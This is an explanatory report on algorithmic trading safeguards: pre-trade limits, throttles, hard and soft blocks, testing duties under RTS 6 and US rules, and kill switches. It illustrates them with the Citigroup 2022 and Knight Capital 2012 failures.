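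A message limit caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations in a given time. The throttle on repeated execution counts how many times a strategy has acted. The fund's program should need 200 child orders, so the firm might set this throttle at 250. Under RTS 6, the system must disable itself when the count reaches the limit and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This protects against loops like the one that ruined Knight Capital in 2012.

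These controls are designed to catch mistakes, and none of them measures how many buyers are waiting. The sell program of 6 May 2010 would probably have passed them, because its user intended to sell 75,000 contracts and the program sold them in orders of ordinary size near the current price.

### Blocks and warnings

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then decide to go ahead. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft ones. ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can override it, even if it delays the order. Traders must not get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order.

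Splitting an order to get under a limit can be costly, as the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading firm shows. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup, so the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed that the purchase had failed and got around the limit by splitting the order in two, then sent the first part into the closing auction with no limit on price. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

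Soft blocks exist because a limit low enough to catch most mistakes also catches many legitimate orders. A warning lets the firm set a low limit without stopping business, but traders who see too many warnings learn to dismiss them. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up about price limits, which a software change had wrongly added to a basket of orders. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data. Parasuraman's volunteers missed faults because their machine was usually right, and the often pointless warnings at Citigroup had much the same effect.

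ESMA recommends making a soft block take a little effort to override, for instance by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. Repeated warnings should also alert the staff who monitor trading in real time. Firms should count how often each control triggers and use the figures when they review their limits. A warning that traders override every day is probably set too low, and a hard block that has never triggered may be set too high to be useful.

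### How a throttle works

The simplest throttle counts messages and resets the count every second. With a limit of 100 a second, a program can still send 200 messages almost together, 100 at the very end of one second and 100 at the start of the next.

The token bucket, a standard algorithm from computer networking, avoids this problem. The system keeps a count of tokens, which rises at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum. Each message uses one token. If no token is available, the system rejects the message or makes it wait. The count at any moment is:

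tokens = min(capacity, previous tokens + refill rate × seconds since the last update)

Suppose the bucket holds up to 100 tokens, refills at 50 a second, and starts full. If the program reacts to some news by sending 80 messages at once, all of them go out and 20 tokens remain. One second later there are 70 tokens, so if the program tries to send another 80 messages, only 70 go out. Over any period of *t* seconds, the program can send at most 100 + 50*t* messages, so the capacity limits the size of a burst and the refill rate limits the long-run speed.

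A fault at Citigroup in May 2021 shows how quickly a runaway program can produce orders. According to the PRA, one client's order generated about 600 child orders a second, and had generated 1,066,493 by the time technical staff cancelled the parent order. At that rate, the program must have run for about half an hour. With the example throttle, the bucket would have emptied in about 0.18 seconds, after 109 messages. After that, only one order in twelve would have got through, but about 89,000 would still have reached the exchange in half an hour.

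A limit on repeated execution stops a faulty program, while a token bucket only slows it down. With a maximum of 1,000 repeats, Citigroup's program would have shut down in less than two seconds.

Citigroup had accidentally switched off its check for duplicate orders. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to remove some checks from the software that sends orders to exchanges, because another system already performed them. A bug in that change also disabled the checks on duplicates, volume and price. The staff watching for problems received no alert, because a disabled check can't trigger one, and it was the exchange that spotted the fault.

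Throttles that are too tight can also do harm. A market-making program sends far more messages when prices move quickly, many of them to cancel offers at prices that are now wrong. A throttle that blocks those cancellations leaves the firm exposed to trades it no longer wants. It therefore makes sense to let cancellations through even when the bucket is empty.

### Charging for excess messages

Exchanges can also discourage excessive messages by charging for them. The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders a trader sends for each resulting trade. From September 2012, the Oslo stock exchange charged members whose ratio exceeded 70. Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchange Fee Structure May Save HFT From Regulatory Claws* that the exchange planned to count mainly orders that a member cancelled or changed within one second.

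If the exchange counts only orders cancelled within a second of being sent, a member that makes 100 trades and cancels 8,000 orders that quickly has a ratio of 80 and pays the fee. If the member leaves 1,500 of those orders open for slightly longer than a second, the ratio falls to 65 and the member does not pay the fee, although it has sent just as many orders.

*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2014) reports that members quickly changed their behaviour to avoid Oslo's fee. In the version published in 2018, Jørgensen and colleagues report that the measured ratios fell, while spreads, volatility and the quantity of waiting orders hardly changed. Liquidity worsened in Italy and Canada when similar measures came in. The researchers think Oslo avoided this because it designed its fee to encourage traders to keep posting offers.

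That explanation is plausible, but other differences between the three markets could also account for the result. If Oslo's traders mostly responded by waiting a little longer before cancelling, it is not surprising that the market hardly changed.

The fee is a poor safety control because the member pays it after a runaway program's orders have already reached the exchange. The order-to-trade ratio is also a poor measure of the risk of losing money, because a program that sells far too many shares will have a low ratio if it keeps finding buyers.

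### What the rules require

The SEC proposed the main US rule on pre-trade controls, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in January of that year, before the May crash, and adopted the final version in November. The proposal covered both direct market access and sponsored access, in which a client uses the broker's identity to send orders to an exchange. Without a check by the broker, a client's faulty program could run up losses that the broker would have to cover.

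The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires two groups of controls. Financial controls must reject orders that would take a client, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits or look like duplicates. Regulatory controls must block an order if it breaks a rule that applies before sending, such as a ban on a particular client trading a particular share. They must also keep unauthorised people out of the trading system and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

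The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these controls, so a client's promise that its own software includes the checks is not enough. As a narrow exception, the broker can assign regulatory controls by written contract to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but the broker remains responsible for them. It cannot assign the financial controls. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

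RTS 6 covers much of the same ground, but it applies directly to firms that trade by algorithm as well as to those that give clients access:

| | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the checks | Brokers, on their own and their clients' orders | Algorithmic trading firms, and firms that give clients direct access |
| Price and size | Limits on each order or over a short period | Price collars, maximum value and maximum volume |
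| Speed and repetition | Rejection of apparent duplicates | Message limits and throttles on repeated execution |
| Credit | Preset credit or capital limits | Checks on clients' orders, based on each client's credit and risk limits |
| Control of settings for clients' orders | Broker, with a narrow exception | Firm that provides the access |
| Yearly duty | Documented review and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and validation report, with senior management's approval |

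The European list is more specific about runaway programs. The US certification puts one named person's credibility at stake, which may get a chief executive's attention more than a long internal report would. Neither rule sets numerical limits. US brokers must choose "appropriate" limits, and ESMA lets each firm decide where to set its hard blocks, as long as it documents its reasoning. A firm can therefore have every required control and still set its limits too high to stop a serious mistake.

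In June 2026 the SEC proposed changing the Market Access Rule as part of a much larger reform (*The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, 2026). The reform's main aim is to abolish Rule 611, which requires exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than another venue is displaying. A broker that routes orders between venues to help an exchange comply with Rule 611 is now exempt from most of the Market Access Rule, though it must still check price, size and duplicates. Without Rule 611 this exemption would have no purpose, so the SEC would delete it for shares and keep a similar one for options.

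The SEC calls this a conforming amendment, and it would not change the required checks, the broker's control over them or the annual certification. It would slightly broaden the rule, however, because some brokers that route share orders for exchanges would become subject to all of it. The proposal as a whole would loosen US market regulation considerably. The comment period closed on 17 August.

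### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system, but put 58 million in the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

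The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for the price was down, and the system had substituted −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who expected to see 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them. Most of the others were soft warnings that a single order was worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30% of the average daily volume in that share. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket also triggered, but without price data the system could not give the total, and the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

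The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override. A final box showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders then went to an algorithm that would spread the sales over the day.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
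| The system suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Most of the suspensions seem to have come from limits on message rate, since one monitoring team's software filtered out 226 alerts of that kind. These limits therefore played a large part in catching a mistake about size, which is a good reason to have several overlapping controls.

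At 9:07 the trader saw in a risk system that there was a large and growing short position, and realised something was wrong. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, after several attempts. By then the blocks and suspensions had stopped about 94% of the basket by value, and the algorithm had sold only a small part of the rest because it was scheduled to sell over the whole day. Citigroup had still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the amount the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

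The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members rang other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team emailed them about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

Several limits existed but were too high or in the wrong place. The hard block on each share order was set at $2 billion, while the average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. That threshold was raised from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The control suspended only eight orders on 2 May.

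Citigroup also had no hard block in London on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped every order. That is true for a $444 billion basket, but the limit Citigroup later set in London was $4 billion. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, nearly three times what the firm sold on 2 May, would still pass. The soft limit of $100 million was much closer to the size of the intended trade. It would have been more useful for the system to refuse the basket when it could not calculate the value.

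The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had been complaining about the firm's controls since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to the firms it regulates about hard and soft blocks on large trades, and that same month Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed a maximum order value about 985 times without approval, unaware that the firm's policy required it.

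Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors had found during those years, but it didn't add the missing basket limit until 11 days after the accident.

### ESMA's briefing of February 2026

The crash of May 2022 also led to a wider European investigation. Supervisors first sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. In January 2024, ESMA launched a joint exercise with national supervisors to examine pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2024). ESMA's briefing calls the exercise a follow-up to "the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics". CMS dates the exercise to 2022, but that was the year of the crash.

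The exercise was over by July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust". It published the resulting guidance as a briefing on 26 February 2026, almost four years after the crash. Firms that depart from the briefing do not have to explain why, but much of it interprets binding duties in RTS 6, so a firm that ignores it risks breaching them.

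The briefing also addresses firms that might argue the rules do not apply to them. A trader who approves every order is still trading algorithmically if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity. Using software only to point out opportunities does not count as algorithmic trading. ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Even firms that trade entirely by hand should have some way to stop erroneous orders, under more general risk management rules.

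ESMA also defines a trading strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined objective and results in observable trading behaviour. Without a common definition, one firm might treat many activities as a single strategy while another claimed to have thousands. The definition is meant to let supervisors trace a market disturbance to a particular strategy, which is difficult when a firm runs many algorithms at once.

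A firm that buys or rents its trading software remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without asking the supplier. A firm that gives clients direct access to the market must run its own checks on their orders, even if the clients have checks too, and only the firm can change the settings on its checks.

ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, using a written, data-based method that reflects how volatile and liquid each instrument is. Firms should test the controls before using them, after major changes, and after any incident that suggests they are not working. ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure how their orders affect prices during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. This is the closest the guidance comes to addressing a thin market like that of 6 May 2010.

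Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time. The head of the trading desk is not independent enough for this purpose, and the IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader. Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. In their annual self-assessments, they should state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6.

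ESMA's briefing covers artificial intelligence briefly and applies existing duties to it, since MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI specifically. ESMA says supervisors should check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments. RTS 6 already requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA infers that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. It also notes that trading by AI is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

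The most specific advice comes from ESMA and concerns firms that use AI, such as reinforcement learning or generative AI, to generate trading signals. A conventional algorithm then turns the signals into orders, often with no human involved. When these firms set their pre-trade controls, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce.

This approach is sensible because a pre-trade control, such as a €50,000 limit, works equally well whether an order comes from a person, a simple formula or a neural network. Choosing the right limit is harder, since firms usually base it on past behaviour, and a retrained model may behave differently. The duty to explain is the weakest part of ESMA's approach, because a compliance officer can describe a neural network's inputs and training without knowing why it produced a sell order on a particular morning.

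### Where these controls stand in 2026

Pre-trade controls have persisted in Europe. RTS 6 is still in force, EU supervisors spent 2024 checking compliance, and the FCA did its own review in 2025. In the United States, the Market Access Rule has hardly changed since 2010, and the pending proposal would not change its main requirements. The evidence that the US rule has persisted is weaker, because the text of a rule doesn't show how often SEC examiners test brokers' controls.

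By 2024, price collars and size limits were familiar controls on a familiar kind of trading, yet supervisors gave them a great deal of attention, so novelty alone does not explain this record well. AI may have influenced the content of ESMA's guidance, but the exercise behind it began as a response to the crash.

Accidents explain the timing much better. The European investigation followed the crash of May 2022, and Citigroup fixed its most important gap within days of its own error. But the SEC proposed the Market Access Rule before the crash of May 2010, and the PRA had been criticising Citigroup's controls for years before the 2022 error, which suggests that accidents were not the only cause. As for the risk explanation, supervisors clearly believed that erroneous orders were dangerous, but ESMA's briefing doesn't estimate how often they occur or what they cost.

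The controls survived between accidents partly because they are cheap. A size limit also protects the firm's own money, so firms have little reason to lobby against one. They have less reason to set it low, and a limit that protects a large bank's finances can still be far too high to protect the market. Citigroup bore the $48 million loss on its own trades, but investors who sold during those minutes also got worse prices.

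## Testing before deployment and after changes

Testing is supposed to find a program's faults before it sends any orders, while pre-trade controls stop a faulty program's orders one at a time. Firms usually test a program because they have just written or changed it, so testing depends on novelty more than the other controls do.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires several stages of testing for programs that send trading orders. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new program and each substantial update.

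### From the test system to the market

Conformance testing checks that a trading program interacts as intended with the exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers, and that it processes the exchange's data correctly. If the exchange quotes a share at 250 pence and the program reads the figure as £250, a conformance test should expose the mistake within a few messages. However, a program that will sell at any price can pass the same test, because every order it sends is in the right format.

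Firms must repeat the conformance test when the exchange makes a material change to its own system, so some unchanged programs do get retested.

Simulation tests the program's decisions in an environment separate from the firm's live systems. The firm checks that the program does nothing unintended, keeps working in a stressed market and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The FCA found in 2025 that some firms replay past periods of stress and others invent scenarios. A simulation can run through months of trading in a few hours, including crashes that a live trial would probably never encounter. It is good at finding logic errors, such as doubling an order when a price is missing.

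The next stage is a limited live release. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of exchanges it uses. The preamble to RTS 6 says the firm should set cautious limits and monitor the program more closely, even if it has already worked well on another exchange.

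A limited release shows how the program behaves with real counterparties, which no simulation can fully reproduce. But because the trial is kept small for safety, it can't reveal problems that appear only when the program trades in bulk. It can also miss rare market conditions. A condition that occurs on one trading day in 250 has only about an 8% chance of occurring during a 20-day trial.

### What a simulation leaves out

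Recorded prices do not respond to the program under test. Suppose a program sells 1,000 shares a minute for ten minutes, and the recorded price stays at €20. In the replay, it sells all 10,000 shares at €20, because the recording comes from a day when the program was not selling. In a live market, each sale would use up waiting buy orders and might lower the price by 2 cents. If the price never recovered, the tenth sale would be at €19.82.

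A firm can estimate that effect fairly well from its past trades. Other programs' reactions are much harder to estimate. Say that a sale first lowers the price by *d* cents, and that each cent of decline makes other programs sell enough to take off another *f* cents. Their selling causes more selling, so the falls add up:

total fall = *d* + *df* + *df*² + … = *d* / (1 − *f*), if *f* is less than 1

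With an initial fall of 2 cents, the total is 4 cents if *f* is 0.5 and 20 cents if *f* is 0.9. If *f* reaches 1, the price keeps falling until something else stops it, such as new buyers or a circuit breaker. A plain replay effectively sets *d* to zero, so it gives no information about *f*.

The sell program of 6 May 2010 created its own feedback loop, because it sold at a pace set by trading volume and its sales helped to raise that volume. A test that replayed an earlier day's trading would probably have made the program look harmless, because the recorded volume would not have responded to its sales.

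A firm can instead build an artificial market whose simulated traders react to its program. But it has to guess how competitors' programs behave, because competitors keep their code secret. The firm can try a range of values for *f* to see how bad the results could be, but the simulation cannot show which value is right.

### Which changes count

After release, RTS 6 requires a review before any material change to the live trading environment. The depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change. The firm must also record when it made each material change to its trading software, who made it, who approved it and what it was.

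RTS 6 doesn't define "material". In its 2026 briefing, ESMA describes a material change as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It suggests that firms consider retesting when they:

- alter how the program chooses price, timing or quantity
- change the types of order it uses or how it splits them
- use it for new instruments or on new exchanges
- adjust its risk limits or alerts
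- replace a data feed or an outside supplier
- retrain a machine-learning component

This broad list usefully includes changes outside the program itself, but small adjustments can still add up without triggering a test. If a firm raises a setting by 2% each time it recalibrates, the setting doubles after 35 rounds, though no single change looks worth testing. The firm could detect this drift by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested. If it compared each version only with the previous one, every change would look small, much as each damaged O-ring on the space shuttle looked acceptable beside the one before.

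Requiring the review to match the size of the change has a similar weakness, because a small change can have very large effects, as Citigroup found after removing some redundant checks in 2021.

Each firm must also validate its trading systems, algorithms and strategies once a year, whether or not it has changed them. The risk management department writes a validation report, and internal auditors check it if the firm has any. The firm must then fix any deficiencies the report identifies.

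The yearly exercise includes the capacity tests at twice the recent peak load. These can reveal that a monitoring screen freezes under load, but not that a program makes bad decisions while running quickly and reliably.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for its order router so that its customers could take part. The router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The account below follows the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

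The router still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody tested Power Peg after the move, and if an order activated it, it would now send child orders without stopping.

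The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would start the new feature instead. From 27 July, staff installed the update in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. Releasing the code in stages gave little protection, because the orders that would use it were not due until 1 August.

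That morning, some customers sent orders for pre-market trading. From about 8:01, an internal system responded to these orders with emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router, which kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders from small investors led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

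Senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volume was high.

Technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too. Reverting to the previous version is a common response to a failed update, but it only helps if that version is safe.

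By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the malfunction. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss, in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had by then merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

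The new code worked on every server that had it, so testing it more thoroughly would not have prevented the accident. The danger was in an old feature that Knight had not used for nine years and had not retested after breaking it in 2005. The update activated this feature while drawing attention to the new one. Two inexpensive checks could have helped: according to the SEC, a second person reviewing the installation could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the disabled counter.

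Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the Market Access Rule took effect in July 2011, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and later reviews did not cover unused code either. On a Monday morning in October 2011, after a weekend exercise, one trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

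Knight also had checks on orders before they reached the router, but few on the orders it sent out. A throttle on repeated execution at the router's exit would have stopped Power Peg even if nobody knew it existed. This is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone, because a test covers only the parts of a system that somebody thought to include.

### American guidance and European duties

The SEC held a public discussion of trading technology in October 2012, two months after Knight's failure. In November 2014 it adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which covers exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems. Those covered must periodically stress-test their capacity, keep their development and testing methods up to date, and review their systems every year. They must also test their backup arrangements with important members at least once a year.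 Under a similar EU rule, exchanges must assess their own compliance before they deploy a trading system and at least once a year, according to Better Regulation's *Article 2 Self-assessments of compliance with Article 48 of Directive 2014/65/EU*.

Regulation SCI does not cover brokers' trading algorithms, so it would not have required Knight to test its router. Brokers instead got guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises them. In 2015, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* recommended much of what RTS 6 later required, including a separate test environment, a small pilot phase and a process for approving changes. It also suggested that people other than the developers test the code, and that firms keep retrievable copies of old versions.

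Although the notice lists these practices for firms to "consider", testing is not entirely voluntary in the United States. FINRA wrote that firms must have appropriate procedures to review and test their algorithms, which it treats as part of their general duty to supervise their trading. It had already settled several cases after investigating problems with firms' trading systems. The SEC used a rule that does not mention code or testing to penalise Knight for poor control of its software.

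| | Exchanges | Firms that trade by algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Self-assessment before deploying a trading system, then every year | Conformance tests, simulation, limited release, review of changes, yearly validation |
| US | Capacity tests, yearly reviews and backup tests under Regulation SCI | General duty to supervise, with detailed practices that FINRA only suggests |

The practical difference is mostly timing. A European supervisor can ask for the record of a particular test before anything goes wrong, and the lack of one is itself a breach. An American broker has more freedom to choose tests that suit its business, but may only learn that they were inadequate after an accident or an inspection. One advantage of the American approach is that a firm cannot defend itself simply by completing a list of required tests. This matters because a firm can have a good deal of paperwork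 and still test inadequately, as Knight did.

According to freewritings.law (2025), an SEC proposal published in April 2023 would have extended Regulation SCI to a broader range of important market participants, including the largest brokers, such as those with at least 10% of trading in US shares. A firm of Knight's size in 2012 would have been close to that threshold.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with thirteen others, so the extension was never adopted. Proskauer's *SEC withdraws fourteen rule proposals* explains that any new attempt would have to begin with a fresh proposal and public comment. The CFTC also never adopted the tests it had proposed for futures traders in Regulation AT.

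### An unchanged program in a changed market

Most of the testing in RTS 6 follows a change to the program, the firm's systems or the exchange's systems. But a program can become dangerous without any of these changing. Suppose a firm tests its program when *f*, the strength of other programs' reactions, is 0.5. A sale that first lowers the price by 2 cents eventually lowers it by 4. Over the next two years, other firms adopt strategies that sell when prices fall, and *f* rises to 0.9. The same sale by the unchanged program now eventually lowers the price by 20 cents.

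Something like this seems to have happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds that picked shares by statistical model lost heavily within days while the wider market looked fairly calm. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one fund had sold a large portfolio in a hurry, which caused losses at other funds holding similar shares and led some of them to sell too. Each fund could have tested its own model carefully and still missed how many others used a similar one.

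Knight's failure also affected the prices other firms faced. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Other firms' programs had to trade at those prices, even if the programs had been tested recently.

ESMA partly addresses this by expecting firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions. Its list of reasons to retest the algorithms themselves does not include such a change, though ESMA says the list is not exhaustive.

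A defender of RTS 6 could reply that the yearly validation already covers old programs. It applies to every algorithm a firm uses, and a firm could easily include the latest market data. According to the FCA, some firms already run simulations often and quickly add new periods of stress to their test data. RTS 6 also requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and liquidity alter the effect of their orders. On this view, firms can rely on tests after a change to deal with new faults and on regular validation for the rest.

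Repeating simulations with new data works reasonably well for gradual changes, such as a slow decline in the number of waiting orders, but less well for sudden ones. If the market changes at a random point in the year, the next yearly validation is six months away on average. On 6 May 2010, buyers disappeared within minutes. New data also show how other programs behaved, but not how they would react to the program under test. A firm needs live monitoring and pre-trade controls for these cases, however often it repeats its simulations.

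Regular reviews can also miss the same problem every time. In March 2012, less than five months before the router failed, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification under the Market Access Rule, believing that the firm complied.

Retesting when a measurement crosses a threshold could work better than retesting on a fixed date. A firm might retest a program when its share of trading in an instrument doubles, or when the usual quantity of waiting orders falls by half. These figures are easy to collect. They would not fully show how competitors might react, but they would help firms notice an old program when its risk had probably grown.

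### Testing rules in 2026

The EU's article on conformance testing has not changed since it took effect in January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 6 Conformance testing*. Testing was also one of the areas in which ESMA tried to make national supervision more consistent in 2026. The UK's version of the testing duties keeps the same stages. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures that led to unintended positions.

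In the United States, Regulation SCI remains in force for exchanges. FINRA still lists its testing advice for brokers as practices that firms "can employ".

The novelty explanation fits these testing rules better than it fits the rules on pre-trade controls. A price collar checks every order, however old the program, while firms run most tests only when something is new or has changed. The EU's yearly validation is the main exception, since it requires firms to examine programs even if they haven't changed.

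Accidents explain more of the timing in the United States, where the SEC's discussion, Regulation SCI and FINRA's notice all came within three years of Knight's failure. They do not explain why the SEC left brokers out of Regulation SCI, even though one of the most spectacular recent failures had been at a broker. Cost is a plausible reason, because testing requires skilled staff and separate systems, while a size limit is only a software setting. Politics probably explains the withdrawal in 2025. The SEC dropped fourteen of the previous administration's proposals on the same day, on subjects as different as cybersecurity and conflicts of interest, so the decision does not appear to be based on a new study of how often brokers' systems fail.

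## Kill switches and trading halts

When tests and pre-trade controls fail, someone has to stop the trading. A firm can shut down its own program, an exchange can cut off a firm's access, and automatic rules can pause trading in one share or in the whole market.

| | Who decides | Trigger | Open orders | Positions | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's kill switch | The firm's staff, or a limit they set | Suspected fault | Firm cancels them | Firm keeps them | Lost business, broken hedges |
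| Exchange's kill switch | Exchange, sometimes at the request of the firm or a regulator | Firm cannot cancel, duplicated orders, suspension | Exchange cancels them | Firm keeps them | Firm cannot trade there while prices move |
| Pause in one US share | Automatic rule | Price stuck at the edge of a band | Most wait for an auction | Owners keep them | Funds that hold the share become hard to price |
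| US market-wide halt | Automatic rule | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Most wait; traders can usually cancel | Owners keep them | Nobody can raise cash or hedge with shares |

### A firm stopping its own program

Article 12 of RTS 6 contains the European kill switch requirement, which the UK version keeps in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that record, a firm with one faulty algorithm among fifty would have to cancel all its orders or search for the fault while the algorithm kept trading.

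The European Commission also requires that compliance staff can always contact the people who control the kill switch, or can use it themselves. This is sensible because the trader who started a program may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong.

Article 12 only covers cancelling orders, which is not enough to stop a runaway program. If staff had cancelled every open order from Citigroup's faulty program of May 2021, the program would have sent about 600 new ones within a second. A useful kill switch has to block new orders first and then cancel the old ones. Even then, some orders will trade before the cancellation reaches the exchange.

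RTS 6 leaves the firm to judge when to use the switch. Stopping a program that is working properly can expose the firm to unintended risk. Suppose a program buys €10 million of shares and sells index futures to protect against a general fall in the market. If staff stop it after it has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures, the firm holds the shares without that protection.

It is still usually right to stop early. Say that a false alarm costs €50,000, and that a runaway program would lose €1 million while staff investigated. If *p* is the probability that the program really is faulty, stopping it at once is cheaper on average when:

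*p* × €1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × €50,000

This is true whenever *p* is above about 5%, so staff should stop the program even if they think it is probably fine. The calculation optimistically assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. But few people will shut down a profitable program over a 5% chance that it is faulty unless a written procedure requires it, and Knight Capital had no such procedure in 2012.

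The United States imposes no equally specific duty. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed their limits, and many exchanges offer their members a kill switch. The CFTC's abandoned Regulation AT would have required futures traders to have one.

### An exchange cutting off a firm

An exchange's kill switch is useful when a firm has lost control of its own systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks for help because a technical problem prevents it from deleting them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading.

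CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) describes how BrokerTec, its bond trading platform, applies the rule. A customer, BrokerTec itself, a regulator or a clearing house can start the process. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and takes the loss if one of them cannot pay, so it may want to stop a firm that is running out of money even if the firm's software is working properly.

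The conditions in RTS 7 are narrow for good reason. An exchange sees a firm's orders on its own market but not what the firm is doing elsewhere, so a burst of selling that looks like a fault may be one half of a hedge. If the exchange guesses wrong, it locks a solvent firm out of the market just when the firm most needs to trade, and other traders lose a buyer or seller. But an exchange that waits for a request relies on a firm that may not have noticed the problem, as happened at Citigroup in 2021.

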